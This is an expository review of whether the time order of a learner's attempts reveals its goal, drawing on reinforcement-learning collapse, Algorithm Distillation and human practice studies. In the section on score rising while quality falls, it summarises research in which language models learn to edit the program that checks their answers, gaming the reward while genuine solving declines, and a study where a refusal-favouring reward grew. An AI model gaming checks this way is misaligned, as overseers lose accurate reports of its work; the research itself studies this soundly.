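Over the whole run, time order ranks only about 2 per cent of pairs correctly. In this case a longer record makes the ranking worse, and comparing early attempts with late ones does not help, because the late ones are the failures. An attempt is cut short if the ant jumps too high, so an observer who assumed that later attempts were better could conclude that the ant was trying to jump.

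Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Most of the network's units became inactive, and its weights grew steadily. Penalising large weights reduced the decline. Combining a slight penalty with continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of little-used units during training, worked better still. An observer seeing only the ant's movements would not know whether its trainer had used these methods.

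The collapse also occurs in tasks other than the ant. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found collapses in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per setting. Collapses happened sooner when PPO made more passes over each batch of experience. PPO's limit on the size of each update is meant to prevent sudden damage, but it stopped working once the network's internal representation had deteriorated.

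After such a collapse, the network chose among its actions almost uniformly at random, whatever the state. Ranking its attempts by date would place this random behaviour above skilled behaviour. An observer might notice the collapse without knowing any scores, because the learner's actions no longer depend on its situation. A person who was only tired would rarely stop responding to their situation so completely.

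Other work on loss of plasticity points to the same risk but measures it differently. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that a different family of algorithms, which learn the values of actions, gradually lose the ability to learn good policies as they cycle through Atari games. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the problem in several environments for learners that, like PPO, train on fresh experience from their current policy. In that study, continuous regularisation, such as a constant penalty, worked better than occasional interventions. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links PPO's loss of plasticity to how widely the learner varies its actions, and an observer could in principle estimate this variation from the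 learner's behaviour.

### Learning histories as training data

Algorithm Distillation, the 2022 method that trains a network on whole learning histories, depends directly on their order. The histories come from many tasks, and the loss for predicting the learner's actions is

$$L_{\mathrm{AD}}=-\sum_i\sum_t\log M\big(a_t^{(i)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(i)},s_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $M$ is the probability the network gives to action $a_t^{(i)}$ in history $i$, $s_t^{(i)}$ is the current state, and $h_{t-1}^{(i)}$ contains the earlier states, actions and rewards. To predict Alice's moves in her tenth game from her first nine, such a network would have to learn how her play changes with experience. On a new task it predicts the continuation of its own attempts. If the training histories got better over time, the continuation should be better than what came before.

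The network also imitates setbacks and plateaus, so Chen and colleagues filter the histories by the improvement and stability scores described in the previous section. For each task, they add the two scores, discard the history with the lowest total, always accept the one with the highest, and accept each of the others with a probability proportional to where its total falls between these two. They go through the histories repeatedly until the filtered set is as large as the original, so high-scoring histories appear several times.

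The filter can still keep a learner that got steadily worse. The previous section's example histories, one rising from 0 to 4 and one declining from 4 to 0, have totals of 1.75 and 1.5. If the task's only other history is five zeros, with a total of 1, the filter accepts the declining history with a probability of two thirds on each pass.

Filtering nevertheless helped in most tests. The table shows the average percentage gain in return from filtering for Algorithm Distillation (AD) and two related methods. DICP adds planning with a learned model. DPT learns to predict the best action, so its training data must include that action. In the Darkroom tasks, the learner has to find an unknown goal in a grid.

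| Training histories | AD | DICP | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Darkroom tasks | 8.8 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| The same, with 30% of histories from random agents | 27.8 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| The same, with half the data and no random agents | 11.2 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Eight robot-arm tasks | 11.7 | 46.2 | – |
| Four robot-arm tasks, histories from SAC | 44.0 | 9.2 | – |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With random agents in the data, filtering improved AD's results by 91 per cent on one Darkroom task and by 1 to 14 per cent on the other three. On the robot-arm tasks, filtering lowered the results in two of 16 comparisons, by less than 1 per cent each. Each algorithm had only three independent runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

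Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the stability score on one Darkroom task. Moderate weights gave better results than ignoring stability or relying on it almost entirely. This suggests that removing histories with drops helps somewhat beyond removing those with low returns, though a single task is weak evidence.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), a more recent benchmark on cooperation with unfamiliar partners, also filters its histories. It finds raw learning curves too noisy and selects histories with high final performance and large improvement. It presents the steeper curves of the selected histories as validation, but selecting for improvement always produces steeper curves, so they do not show that a network learns better from the selected histories.

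### When the score rises and the quality falls

A learner's measured score can also rise steadily while it does the intended task worse and worse. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that measures both exactly. A language model must combine several given numbers into a formula that yields a target. It writes the formula in one file, and a second file contains the program that checks it. The model can edit both files. During training, it earns a reward if the check passes, plus a small reward for correct formatting. A separate calculation, which the model never sees, records whether the formula solves the original problem.

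Six of the eight models trained directly on this reward improved at the task, and two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the training with models that had not cheated, first giving them about 15,600 worked examples, of which only 1.2 per cent contained cheating. These models almost never cheated at the start of training, but most learned to cheat within 100 steps. For two of them, the share of cheating answers peaked at 80 to 90 per cent during training. Genuine performance got worse as cheating spread, and some models abandoned correct solutions they had been able to find. One of the larger models, Llama3.1-8B, hardly cheated even after seeing the examples.

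The following invented record has the same pattern. For each of five checkpoints, it gives the share of answers that solve the problem and the share that pass only by cheating.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Solved | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cheated | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Passed the check | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

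Ranking by time order matches the score on every pair except one tie, but it gets eight of the ten pairs wrong when judged by the intended goal. The first-step sums are −1.8 for solving the problem and 5.0 for cheating, so the observer infers that the goal is to cheat and that solving the problem is bad.

The inferred direction is a poor description even of the score, because the score values a genuine solution exactly as much as a successful cheat. The direction is 65 degrees from the score and 110 degrees from the intended goal. One could still call the result correct because the reward function did reward passing the check, and an observer who wants to predict the learner may be content with that.

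The usual advice to compare distant stages fails here, because the last attempts exploit the flaw most. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a high score as a sign of real quality early in training, but not under strong optimisation. An observer might therefore do better using only the beginning of the record, and in the table the first two checkpoints alone give the right direction. However, the observer could not tell from the dates where to stop.

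Exploitation can also be partial. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts, rewarding only the format of its answers. The reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. Later answers were slightly better but differed from earlier ones mostly in format, so format would dominate the inferred goal, as tapping did for Alice. In a separate test on safety questions, a reward that favoured refusing to answer rose during training, while a larger model judging the answers rated them lower and lower.

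Filtering records by score does not remove this problem and may make it worse. Khalifa and colleagues took examples from a stronger model, kept only those that passed the check, as is common, and trained models on them. Examples of cheating passed the check, so the models learned to cheat. A filter like Chen and colleagues' would also favour the history of a learner that had found an exploit, because the learner's measured returns are high and rarely drop.

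## Laboratory studies of human practice: plateaus and regressions

Psychologists have recorded people's progress in practice since the 1890s, and one of the earliest records contained a plateau. In 1897 Bryan and Harter published learning curves for telegraphy, based on weekly tests of a few students over several months. The students' speed in sending Morse code rose fairly smoothly, but their speed in receiving it rose, stayed nearly flat for weeks and then rose again.

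Two years later, in *Studies on the Telegraphic Language*, Bryan and Harter attributed the plateau to what they called a hierarchy of habits. A student learns to recognise letters first, then whole words, then phrases. Her receiving speed stalls when she is about as fast as she can get letter by letter but does not yet hear words as units. On this account, she keeps learning during the plateau, but her weekly test scores do not show it.

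Fred Keller, a psychologist who had developed a method for teaching Morse code to American soldiers in the Second World War, argued in *The Phantom Plateau* (1958) that later studies of code learners had failed to reproduce the plateau, so it could not be a normal stage of learning the code. Watson (2002) objected on statistical grounds in a message to a mailing list on hearing research. He admired Bryan and Harter's data but thought the plateaus came more from the viewer's interpretation than from the data.

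Chance can easily produce a flat stretch in a student's results. Suppose her speed rises by one letter per minute every week, and her test scores vary around this trend with a standard deviation of four letters per minute. About 8 per cent of the time, her score will be no higher than it was eight weeks earlier. Forty weekly tests allow 32 such comparisons, so on average two or three will show no gain even though she improved throughout.

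Whether a plateau is real or phantom affects what an observer like Bob can learn from the order of attempts. In a real plateau, the attempts in each pair are equally good, so any habit that changes in the meantime can shape the goal he infers. In a phantom plateau, later attempts are still slightly better on average, so ranking them by time is right slightly more often than it is wrong. Data from a handful of students cannot show which kind is more common. Later studies cannot show this either if they average over students, because people who stall at different times can produce an average that never stalls.

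### Smooth averages from uneven learners

For decades the standard description of practice was the power law, which says how the average time $T$ needed for a task falls with the number of attempts $N$. Its main rival is an exponential law:

$$T_{\text{power}}=A+B\,N^{-c}\qquad\qquad T_{\text{exp}}=A+B\,e^{-cN}$$

Here $A$ is the time that practice cannot improve on, $B$ sets how much there is to gain, and $c$ sets the speed of learning. Each attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining time above $A$ under the exponential law. That fraction shrinks with practice under the power law, so improvement becomes slower and slower but continues for much longer.

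Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued that the power law was a product of averaging. They fitted power and exponential functions to 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential function fitted better in every set of unaveraged data, and averaging shifted the results towards the power function.

The shift happens because people learn at different speeds. Suppose two people start from the same level, and one removes 50 per cent of the excess on each attempt while the other removes 5 per cent. Their average excess falls by 27.5 per cent on the first attempt. After ten attempts the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, and the average falls by only about 5 per cent per attempt. The average looks like the record of a learner who is slowing down, though neither person's rate has changed.

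*Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both*, a study of training for keyhole surgery, found a similar discrepancy. Participants repeated a hand-eye coordination task 69 times. Most individual curves fitted a model with a single phase of exponential improvement, but the group curves fitted one with a fast phase followed by a slow phase.

The choice of law affects how much Bob can learn from late attempts. Let $A$ be 500 milliseconds and $B$ 1,000, and let single attempts vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds. Attempt 400 is slower than attempt 100 in 41 per cent of cases under a power law with $c=0.5$, and in 49 per cent, close to chance, under an exponential law with $c=0.05$. If individuals follow the exponential law, a long record therefore ends in a near-plateau, and waiting longer between attempts does not help.

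Both laws still assume that each person improves smoothly, but even this smoothness may come from averaging across learners. In the invented example below, five learners each make a single jump, at different times and of different sizes.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Learner B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Learner C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
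| Learner D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Learner E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6 |

The average rises at every attempt, by a little less each time, like a textbook learning curve. Time order ranks all 15 pairs of averages correctly, but for the individual learners, 40 of the 75 pairs are ties.

Averaging can also hide setbacks. If each learner loses one point in the attempt just before her jump, the average still rises at every attempt, from −0.2 to 6, but ranking by time now misorders 10 of the 75 pairs of attempts by the same learner. A smooth published curve is therefore poor evidence that time order correctly ranks any one person's attempts. It suggests instead that an observer who can watch many learners with the same goal should average over them before ranking.

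### How abrupt individual curves are

Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) examined the records of individual pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard learning tasks, such as pecking at a lit key or finding a platform in a water maze. They found curves like those in the table. Most animals went abruptly from untrained to well-trained behaviour, and the gradual group curve was an artefact of averaging.

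Harris reached a more moderate conclusion from rats learning to approach a food dispenser. Responding often started late but then increased relatively gradually from trial to trial. One model fitted each rat's behaviour as well as the flexible curve that Gallistel and colleagues had recommended. In this model, learning grows steadily but becomes visible only above a threshold, so the early flat stretch is a plateau in performance but not in learning. Bryan and Harter interpreted their telegraph students' plateaus in the same way.

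Something similar may be common in people. Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, point out that the power and exponential laws both require improvement to slow from the first attempt, which is sometimes clearly false. In most of the task types they examined, the data supported a delayed exponential law, with a slow start before the main gains. This is a problem for time order, which most heavily penalises whatever a learner does in her first attempts, even if she has not yet begun to improve.

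The best evidence of steps in human curves comes from four computerised tasks for training mental skills. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* reports that the group averages followed the power law closely, but a smooth curve best described only 14 to 22 per cent of participants, depending on the task, and the others' curves contained steps. In the underlying study, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 individual curves with 500 measurements each, far more than any laboratory study of practice. They found that performance typically dropped briefly at the start of a new step and then rose above its earlier level. They interpret the steps as changes of strategy, though one cannot tell from the scores alone what people did differently.

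A group curve can also show a regression that no individual had. In *Individual Differences in Learning and Cessation Predict Academic Performance* (2026), people worked on a problem and could stop when they chose. The group's error rate fell quickly over the first several trials and then rose again, probably because those who had solved the problem had left and the late trials came mostly from people who never solved it. Suppose one participant errs 10 per cent of the time and stops after 13 trials, and another errs 50 per cent of the time and continues. The group rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent at trial 14, although neither person's error rate changes.

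Stopping early also shortens plateaus. In that study, people needed a median of 10 trials to reach a stable error rate and stopped a median of 3 trials later. A person with both median values completes 13 trials, which form 78 pairs, and only three of those lie within the final stable stretch. If an experimenter had required her to complete 100 trials, 4,005 of the 4,950 pairs, or 81 per cent, would have been in that stretch. Experiments with a fixed number of attempts may therefore contain many more ties than practice that people end when they are satisfied.

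Some plateaus end without further practice. Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues (2024), in *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase*, studied people tapping a fixed sequence with their fingers and solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs. In such tasks, performance tends to level off within a session, but further gains may appear after a day or two. One hypothesis is that reaching the plateau triggers these gains. If they appear, an observer who used order to rank whole sessions instead of single attempts would get the ranking right, even though the last attempts of the first session had stopped improving.

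### A dip before a leap

When a learner changes her method, performance can fall before it rises. Gray and Lindstedt build a framework around this in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017). Besides plateaus, they look for dips, which are drops that may mark the trial of a new method, and leaps, which are the gains that follow if the method works. They reanalysed two classic studies of individual performance and found plateaus and dips that led to leaps. In a third study, they used changepoint analysis, which detects statistical changes in a series, to locate periods worth examining. According to a description of Gray's research published by the US National Academies, dips only sometimes accompany the discovery of a new method, so their absence does not show that a learner kept to her old one.

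Destefano and Gray (2016) follow such a change in detail in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*. Nine students each played 248 five-minute games of Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists designed for research on learning. The games came in 31 blocks of eight, called hours. Averaged over the nine players, performance followed a textbook learning curve, but every player's own curve had plateaus, dips and leaps.

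The player steers a small spaceship around a fortress and tries to destroy it. This takes at least ten shots with short pauses between them, followed by two in quick succession. Mines appear and chase the ship, and the player cannot damage the fortress while one is on the screen. The player earns points by destroying things, controlling the ship well and in several other ways, and aims for the highest total.

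One student, Player 3534, was on a plateau from hour 15 to hour 18, did worse in hour 19 and reached a new high in hour 20. In hour 19, the total score and all four of its components fell, as did shot accuracy and the number of bonuses collected, but the player destroyed as many fortresses and mines as before. The number of mines destroyed within a second of the fortress also held steady, then rose steeply in hours 20 and 21.

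Destefano and Gray infer that the player was trying a new way of flying. The best players learned to make the fortress vulnerable, wait for the next mine while pointing the ship towards where it would probably appear, and destroy both in quick succession. This requires a different flight path, which would explain why steering and aim got worse while the player was learning it.

Their inference is plausible, but it rests on one player whom they chose because the pattern was there. A very bad hour is usually followed by a better one by chance alone, and the paper does not report how many dips led to nothing. The method for finding changes also sorts the hourly scores into four bands, and Destefano and Gray's own illustration shows that this turns even a perfectly smooth rising curve into a staircase. The plateaus in their analysis may therefore be partly a result of the bands. But banding a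 smooth rising curve would not produce a dip, and the rise in near-simultaneous kills does not depend on the bands.

Related work also supports the emphasis on methods. *Towards Precise Measures of Individual Performance in Complex Tasks* (2021) finds that people tend to improve at Space Fortress by discovering and practicing different methods. It proposes measuring how closely each person's play approaches an optimal method, because the usual scores miss some of the differences between people. According to *Constructing Expertise* (2021), acquired techniques limit expertise in Tetris more than the speed of single keypresses does.

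### What time order does with the dip

None of these studies seems to report the share of attempt pairs in which the later one was worse, but we can calculate a small part of it for Player 3534. Hour 19 fell into a lower band than the four hours before it, so it accounts for at least four such pairs out of the 465 that 31 hours make, or just under 1 per cent. Its coefficient at the first step of fitting is 6, compared with 30 for the last hour, so the dip does little damage to a ranking of the whole record. But if the record had ended at hour 19, that hour would have had the largest coefficient.

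A shorter record shows the effect of stopping early. Suppose Alice plays four games with her old opening, each with a quality of 5, and then switches to a new one. Her next four games have qualities of 3, 7, 8 and 8. Bob has one feature for quality and another that equals 1 in games with the new opening.

| Bob stops after game | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 40% | 27% | 19% | 14% |
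| Sum for quality | −8 | 4 | 22 | 40 |
| Sum for the new opening | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

If he stops during the dip, he concludes that Alice likes the new opening and wants to play badly. Three games later, the sum for quality is clearly positive, although the same four pairs are still wrong. A judge who ranked the first five games by quality would have made the opposite mistake about the opening, giving it a negative weight because the only game that used it was the worst.

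Ranking the games by time order places the new opening above the old one at every stage, and in one sense this is right. Alice chose to switch and kept to the new opening after a bad game, so she presumably expected it to improve her results eventually. Her choice is evidence about her goal that the quality of the fifth game does not provide. But the ranking would be the same if she had switched out of boredom.

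To use the choice itself, Bob needs an account of what Alice stood to gain. Suppose a new method costs $d$ points per game for $m$ games and then earns $g$ points more than the old method in each of the remaining $r$ games. Switching raises her total if

$$r\,g>m\,d$$

Player 3534's dip lasted one hour, or eight games, with 96 games still to come. Losing 1,000 points per game during the dip would have been worthwhile if it led to a gain of more than 83 points in each of the remaining games. A learner can therefore rationally accept a deep dip for a modest improvement only if she has plenty of practice ahead. If Bob sees Alice accept a dip shortly before an important match, he should suspect that she expects to recover quickly or cares about something other than winning it.

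The methods a learner gives up can be just as informative. A mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or another mine, so a player who can repeatedly destroy the fortress within five seconds can keep mines from appearing. Player 3534 tried this in game 74. The number of fortresses destroyed rose sharply, but the score fell by about 2,000 points, roughly 20 per cent, and the player dropped the method at once.

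Bob could conclude from the behaviour alone that the goal was not to destroy as many fortresses as possible, since the player had found a way to do that and rejected it. Ranking the games by time order does not lead to this conclusion because, as with Alice's single experiment, it uses only when the trial happened. The trial in game 74 lowers the weight on destroying fortresses, but the same trial in game 175 would have raised it by as much.

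A change of method can also reveal something about a player's goal, even when the score barely changes. After about 25 hours, another student, Player 4171, began to stop one shot short of making the fortress vulnerable and wait for a mine. Most mines are friendly, and shooting one counts as a hit on the fortress, which saves a shot worth about three points. Even with 30 mines in a game, this adds less than 100 points, and Player 3534's scores were around 10,000. Ordinary variation between games would hide such a small gain in any ranking of attempts by quality. An observer who knew the rules could still infer the goal from the change, because a player who rearranges the whole attack to save three points at a time is almost certainly playing for points.

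## Laboratory studies of human practice: exploration and fatigue

A learner who changes her method may score worse for a while even though she is learning something useful. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, therefore measure learning by later retention and transfer (using a skill in new situations) rather than by results during practice.

A classic 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik showed that learning can occur without a matching improvement in performance. They put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Some rats found food at the end every time, some never did, and some found none until day 11. Up to that day, the last group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Then their errors dropped at once to about the level of the rats that had always found food. They had learned the maze earlier but had no reason to show it. An observer who ranked all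 17 of their runs by date would try to infer a single goal from them, even though there was no food to find for the first ten days.

Skill can also grow after performance has reached its ceiling. In 1929 Krueger asked people to study lists of words until they could recall every word, then had some of them keep studying for the same amount of time again. Those who kept studying remembered more in tests up to 28 days later.

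If practice always improves Alice's skill, time order ranks her skill correctly even when it ranks some of her games wrongly. But Bob has to fit his reward function to the games.

### Mixed practice

Some ways of practising make performance worse during practice but improve learning. In 1979 Shea and Morgan taught people three arm movements, each of which meant knocking over three of six small wooden barriers in a set order. One group practised each movement 18 times in a row, which psychologists call blocked practice. The other group made the same 54 attempts in an unpredictable order. The blocked group was faster during practice, but the mixed group did better overall in tests ten minutes and ten days later, especially when the test was also mixed. The mixed group was also better at a new movement.

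In later studies, this effect was much larger in the laboratory than outside it. In a 2004 review, Brady estimated the advantage of mixed practice at 0.57 standard deviations in basic research and 0.19 in applied research. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the mixed group would outscore one from the blocked group 66 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 55 per cent in applied settings.

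Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning*, pooled 54 studies that tested people at least a day after practice. They found a medium benefit from high contextual interference overall, but almost none in applied settings. The benefit was large for people over 60, medium for younger adults and negligible for those under 18. They excluded dissertations and conference papers, where null results may be more common, so these figures could be too high. Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská (2024), in *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning*, found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations for transfer to new tasks across 34 studies.

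Results also vary between experiments. In *Random Practice Enhances Retention and Spatial Transfer in Force Field Adaptation*, mixed practice improved retention after ten minutes but not after 24 hours. In *Dissociable effects of practice variability on learning motor and timing skills*, mixing tempos made non-musicians' movements worse. Thürer, Gedemer and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Contextual Interference Effect Is Independent of Retroactive Inhibition* that blocked groups' worse test performance is not explained by later blocks interfering with their memory of earlier ones, but also that variable practice does not always help.

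Mixed practice can make a learner's attempts easier to rank by date, whether or not it helps the learner. Suppose Alice practises three openings in four games each. If she practises them in blocks, the quality of her games goes 1, 2, 3, 4 with the first opening, then drops back to 1 and rises the same way with each of the others. If she rotates through the openings instead, she plays half as well, but the quality rises every round, from 0.5 to 1, 1.5 and 2.

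| | Blocked | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 27% | 0% |
| First-step sum for quality | 30 | 45 |
| First-step sum for the third opening | 32 | 8 |

In the blocked record, Bob gives the third opening slightly more weight than he gives quality, only because Alice practised it last. He infers more accurately from the practice that looks worse. He could also avoid the problem by ranking games only against others with the same opening, provided he knows that the openings are separate exercises.

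What a learner practises can also differ from her goal. In a 1978 experiment by Kerr and Booth, children who threw beanbags at a target from two and four feet were later more accurate from three feet than children who had practised only from three. A learner who knew this might deliberately practise from two and four feet to prepare for three. An observer could infer from her improvement that accuracy matters, but not that she was preparing for a distance she never tried.

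### Variation that serves learning

People never repeat a movement exactly, even after long training. *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* distinguishes exploration, in which someone intentionally tries different actions, from motor noise, the variation that remains when they try to repeat a single action. Wu and colleagues reported in 2014 that this noise may help people learn. According to *Can moving in a redundant workspace accelerate motor adaptation?*, they found that people whose movements varied more at the start learned faster, both from rewards and from errors. One possible explanation, according to *Modulating the Structure of Motor Variability for Skill Learning*, is that learners whose movements vary more are more likely to find a movement that succeeds, which the reward then reinforces.

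This finding does not hold in every experiment. *Predicting explorative motor learning* reports a strong negative relationship between motor noise and learning rate, and suggests that the results differ because the tasks did. Wu and colleagues showed their participants a path to follow but rewarded a somewhat different one, so unsteady copying could bring a person closer to the rewarded path by accident. The participants in the newer experiment had only the reward to guide them. *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning* offers another explanation for the results on learning from errors. Wu and colleagues' participants had to reach against complex forces, which may have required some exploration, whereas simple adjustments may not.

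Another problem is that learning itself increases measured variability. Suppose a learner's first five errors are 30, 24, 18, 12 and 6 degrees. She improves by the same amount each time, without any noise, yet the standard deviation of her errors is 9.5 degrees. *Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation* measured variability this way over the first five trials and found that it correlated closely with early improvement in both tasks. In a curling task, people with more early variability also had higher learning rates over the whole block, with a correlation of 0.81, or 0.64 after correcting for early improvement. In a reaching task, the correlation was only 0.21, which could be chance.

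Bob therefore cannot treat variation as a sign that Alice is exploring, but he can check whether she keeps her deviations. Let $x_k$ be some measurable property of attempt $k$, such as the angle of a throw, $m_k$ what the learner aims for, and $e_k$ a random deviation. After each attempt she moves her aim a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards what she just did:

$$x_k=m_k+e_k,\qquad m_{k+1}=m_k+\lambda e_k$$

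The change from one attempt to the next is then $e_{k+1}-(1-\lambda)e_k$, and the correlation between successive changes is

$$\rho=-\frac{1-\lambda}{1+(1-\lambda)^2}$$

The correlation is −0.5 if the learner discards every deviation ($\lambda=0$), because she tends to return to her old aim, and zero if she keeps every deviation ($\lambda=1$). Bob can estimate the correlation without knowing any scores. With 50 attempts, the standard error is about 0.1, which is small enough to tell these two learners apart but too large to distinguish the one who discards every deviation from one who keeps half of each, for whom the correlation is −0.4.

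This check shows whether variation lasts, but not whether it is deliberate. Changes also last when a habit drifts at random, and a failed experiment leaves no more trace than noise. A learner who explores sensibly keeps what works and drops the rest, so Bob would need to know the outcomes to recognise this pattern.

The direction of the variation is also an uncertain guide to the goal. *The Statistical Determinants* describes a throwing task in which people settled on throws where their unavoidable variation reduced accuracy the least. This suggests that a learner may stop correcting whatever does not affect the result. But Wu and colleagues found that repeated exposure to a consistent disturbance increased variation in the dimensions that had mattered for the task. An observer who assumed that learners always become steadier in what matters would misjudge this case.

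There is little evidence on when people explore. In *Expert Motor Synergies Emerge Predominantly Offline During Early Skill Learning*, Kistler, Fakhreddine and colleagues (2026) filmed the fingers of 20 adults who repeatedly typed the same five-key sequence in ten-second bouts with ten-second rests. Some finger patterns appeared only in the first trials. Others, which took up 6 to 20 per cent of the session, emerged and faded in the middle of practice, around the time that the eventually dominant patterns arose. Kistler and colleagues call the short-lived mid-practice patterns exploratory, but say only that they may reflect experimentation. This interpretation rests partly on when the patterns occurred, so it is not independent evidence that exploration comes in bursts. Exploration can also be brief or occasional. Player 3534 of Space Fortress tried one tactic for a single game, and the efficient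 learners in bandit theory keep making occasional tests.

### Fatigue and its after-effects

Fatigue can hide learning without preventing it. In a 1969 experiment by Stelmach, people who practised climbing a ladder with little rest climbed fewer rungs during training than those who had more rest, but they caught up after a delay. Adams and Reynolds reported a similar result in 1954 for Air Force trainees who followed a moving target with a wand.

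Branscheidt, Kassavetis and colleagues (2019), in *Fatigue induces long-lasting detrimental changes in motor-skill learning*, found that some of the damage to learning can outlast the fatigue. They had 38 people learn to pinch a sensor with a precise sequence of forces. Before practice on the first day, 20 of them squeezed until their muscles tired, while the others squeezed only lightly. Nobody was fatigued on the second day, yet the group that had been fatigued still learned more slowly. After two days of practice, they had reached only 68 per cent of the level the others reached after one. A subgroup that kept practising did not catch up until about the end of the third day.

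In another experiment with 20 people, training with a tired right hand also produced less improvement in the rested left hand, so the damage extended beyond the tired muscles. Disrupting activity in the brain's motor cortex after the first day's training partly removed the after-effect on the second day. This suggests that people had stored something unhelpful while practising tired. Five people who tired their muscles on the first day without practising learned normally on the next.

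But in a test with nine people per group, muscle fatigue made no difference to learning a ten-key sequence. The groups were small in all these experiments. The fatigue also came from deliberate squeezing before practice, so fatigue from ordinary practice may do less harm.

The after-effect of fatigue slowed improvement but did not reverse it, since the fatigued group still got better on both days. For a ranking based on time order, the main effect is that attempts differ less in quality, so noise and habits can more easily outweigh the differences. The tired participants also tended to press too hard, despite having less strength. An observer who compared rested attempts with later, tired ones could mistake the greater force for part of the goal.

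### Gains across a ten-second rest

Much shorter rests also affect performance, but psychologists disagree about whether people learn during them. In *A Rapid Form of Offline Consolidation in Skill Learning*, Bönstrup, Iturrate and colleagues (2019) found that early improvement at a motor skill came largely across short rests, and that brain activity during the rests predicted the gains. They proposed that the brain consolidates the skill within seconds, rather than over the hours or days that researchers usually assume.

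The measurement compares single correct sequences. Let $a_n$ be the speed of the first correct sequence in bout $n$, and $b_n$ that of the last. Improvement over $N$ bouts is the sum of changes within bouts and changes across rests:

$$b_N-a_1=\sum_{n=1}^{N}(b_n-a_n)+\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}(a_{n+1}-b_n)$$

Suppose practice raises Alice's speed by 0.1 keypresses per second in every bout, but fatigue lowers it by the same amount and then wears off during the rest. Her measured speed doesn't change within each bout and rises by 0.1 across each rest. All her improvement seems to happen during the rests, although she learned only while practising.

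*Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds* tested whether fatigue explains the gains across rests by halving the practice bouts to five seconds for 181 people. If it did, shorter bouts should cause less fatigue and smaller gains, but early performance was much the same as with ten-second bouts. *Sequence action representations contextualize during early skill learning* repeats this argument and adds that ending bouts at random moments does not affect the gains.

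Gupta and Rickard (2022), in *Dissipation of reactive inhibition is sufficient to explain post-rest improvements*, defended the opposite view. Reactive inhibition is a temporary slowing that builds up during a repetitive task and fades during breaks. Gupta and Rickard trained 159 people with bouts and breaks of different lengths, then gave everyone a five-minute rest. People who had less break time relative to practice improved more after the five-minute rest, as expected if the rest removed accumulated slowing.

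The most direct test compares training with and without rests, as Das, Karagiorgis and colleagues (2025) did in *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition*, with 85 people in the laboratory and 358 online. Both groups practised for the same total time, and the group with rests typed more correct keys during training. But the groups performed about equally well after a three-second countdown, and still did after five minutes.

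In another experiment, some people typed sequences that never repeated, so they could not learn any particular one. Their gains across rests were about as large as those of people who repeated one sequence. Within bouts, the people typing new sequences slowed down markedly, while learning apparently offset much of the slowing in the other group. *Probabilistic Motor Sequence Yields Greater Offline and Less Online Learning* had argued against fatigue because people slowed down on a partly random sequence but not on a fixed one. This result also weakens that argument.

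Das and colleagues attribute some of the gain to planning. People can prepare several keypresses during a pause, and the gains shrank when the screen showed only one key at a time. Planning may also explain the result with five-second bouts, because people can plan during a rest even after a short bout.

Kistler and colleagues, who favour consolidation, responded by citing the finger recordings, in which the patterns changed more across rests than within bouts. The changes across rests also predicted how much people learned. Fatigue might have made the most developed patterns decline late in the session, but they did not. However, all 20 participants had rests, so the experiment could not show that they would have learned less without them. Supporters of consolidation also cite a study in monkeys in which disrupting brain activity during rests reduced the gains. There is similar evidence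 from people, but Das and colleagues reply that the disruption may have impaired planning.

In the latest experiments, reported in *Spaced practice and reactive inhibition have limited or no effects*, Gupta and Rickard (2026) gave one group 1,020 seconds of breaks during training and another 70 seconds. Both groups completed the same number of correct sequences. By the end of training, the group with less rest was clearly slower, by 0.54 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.68 in another. In a test after 15 minutes of mental arithmetic, the gaps had shrunk to 0.14 and 0.15. The evidence that no difference remained was weak. But the group with more rest made more errors in the test, so its small lead in speed may not reflect better learning.

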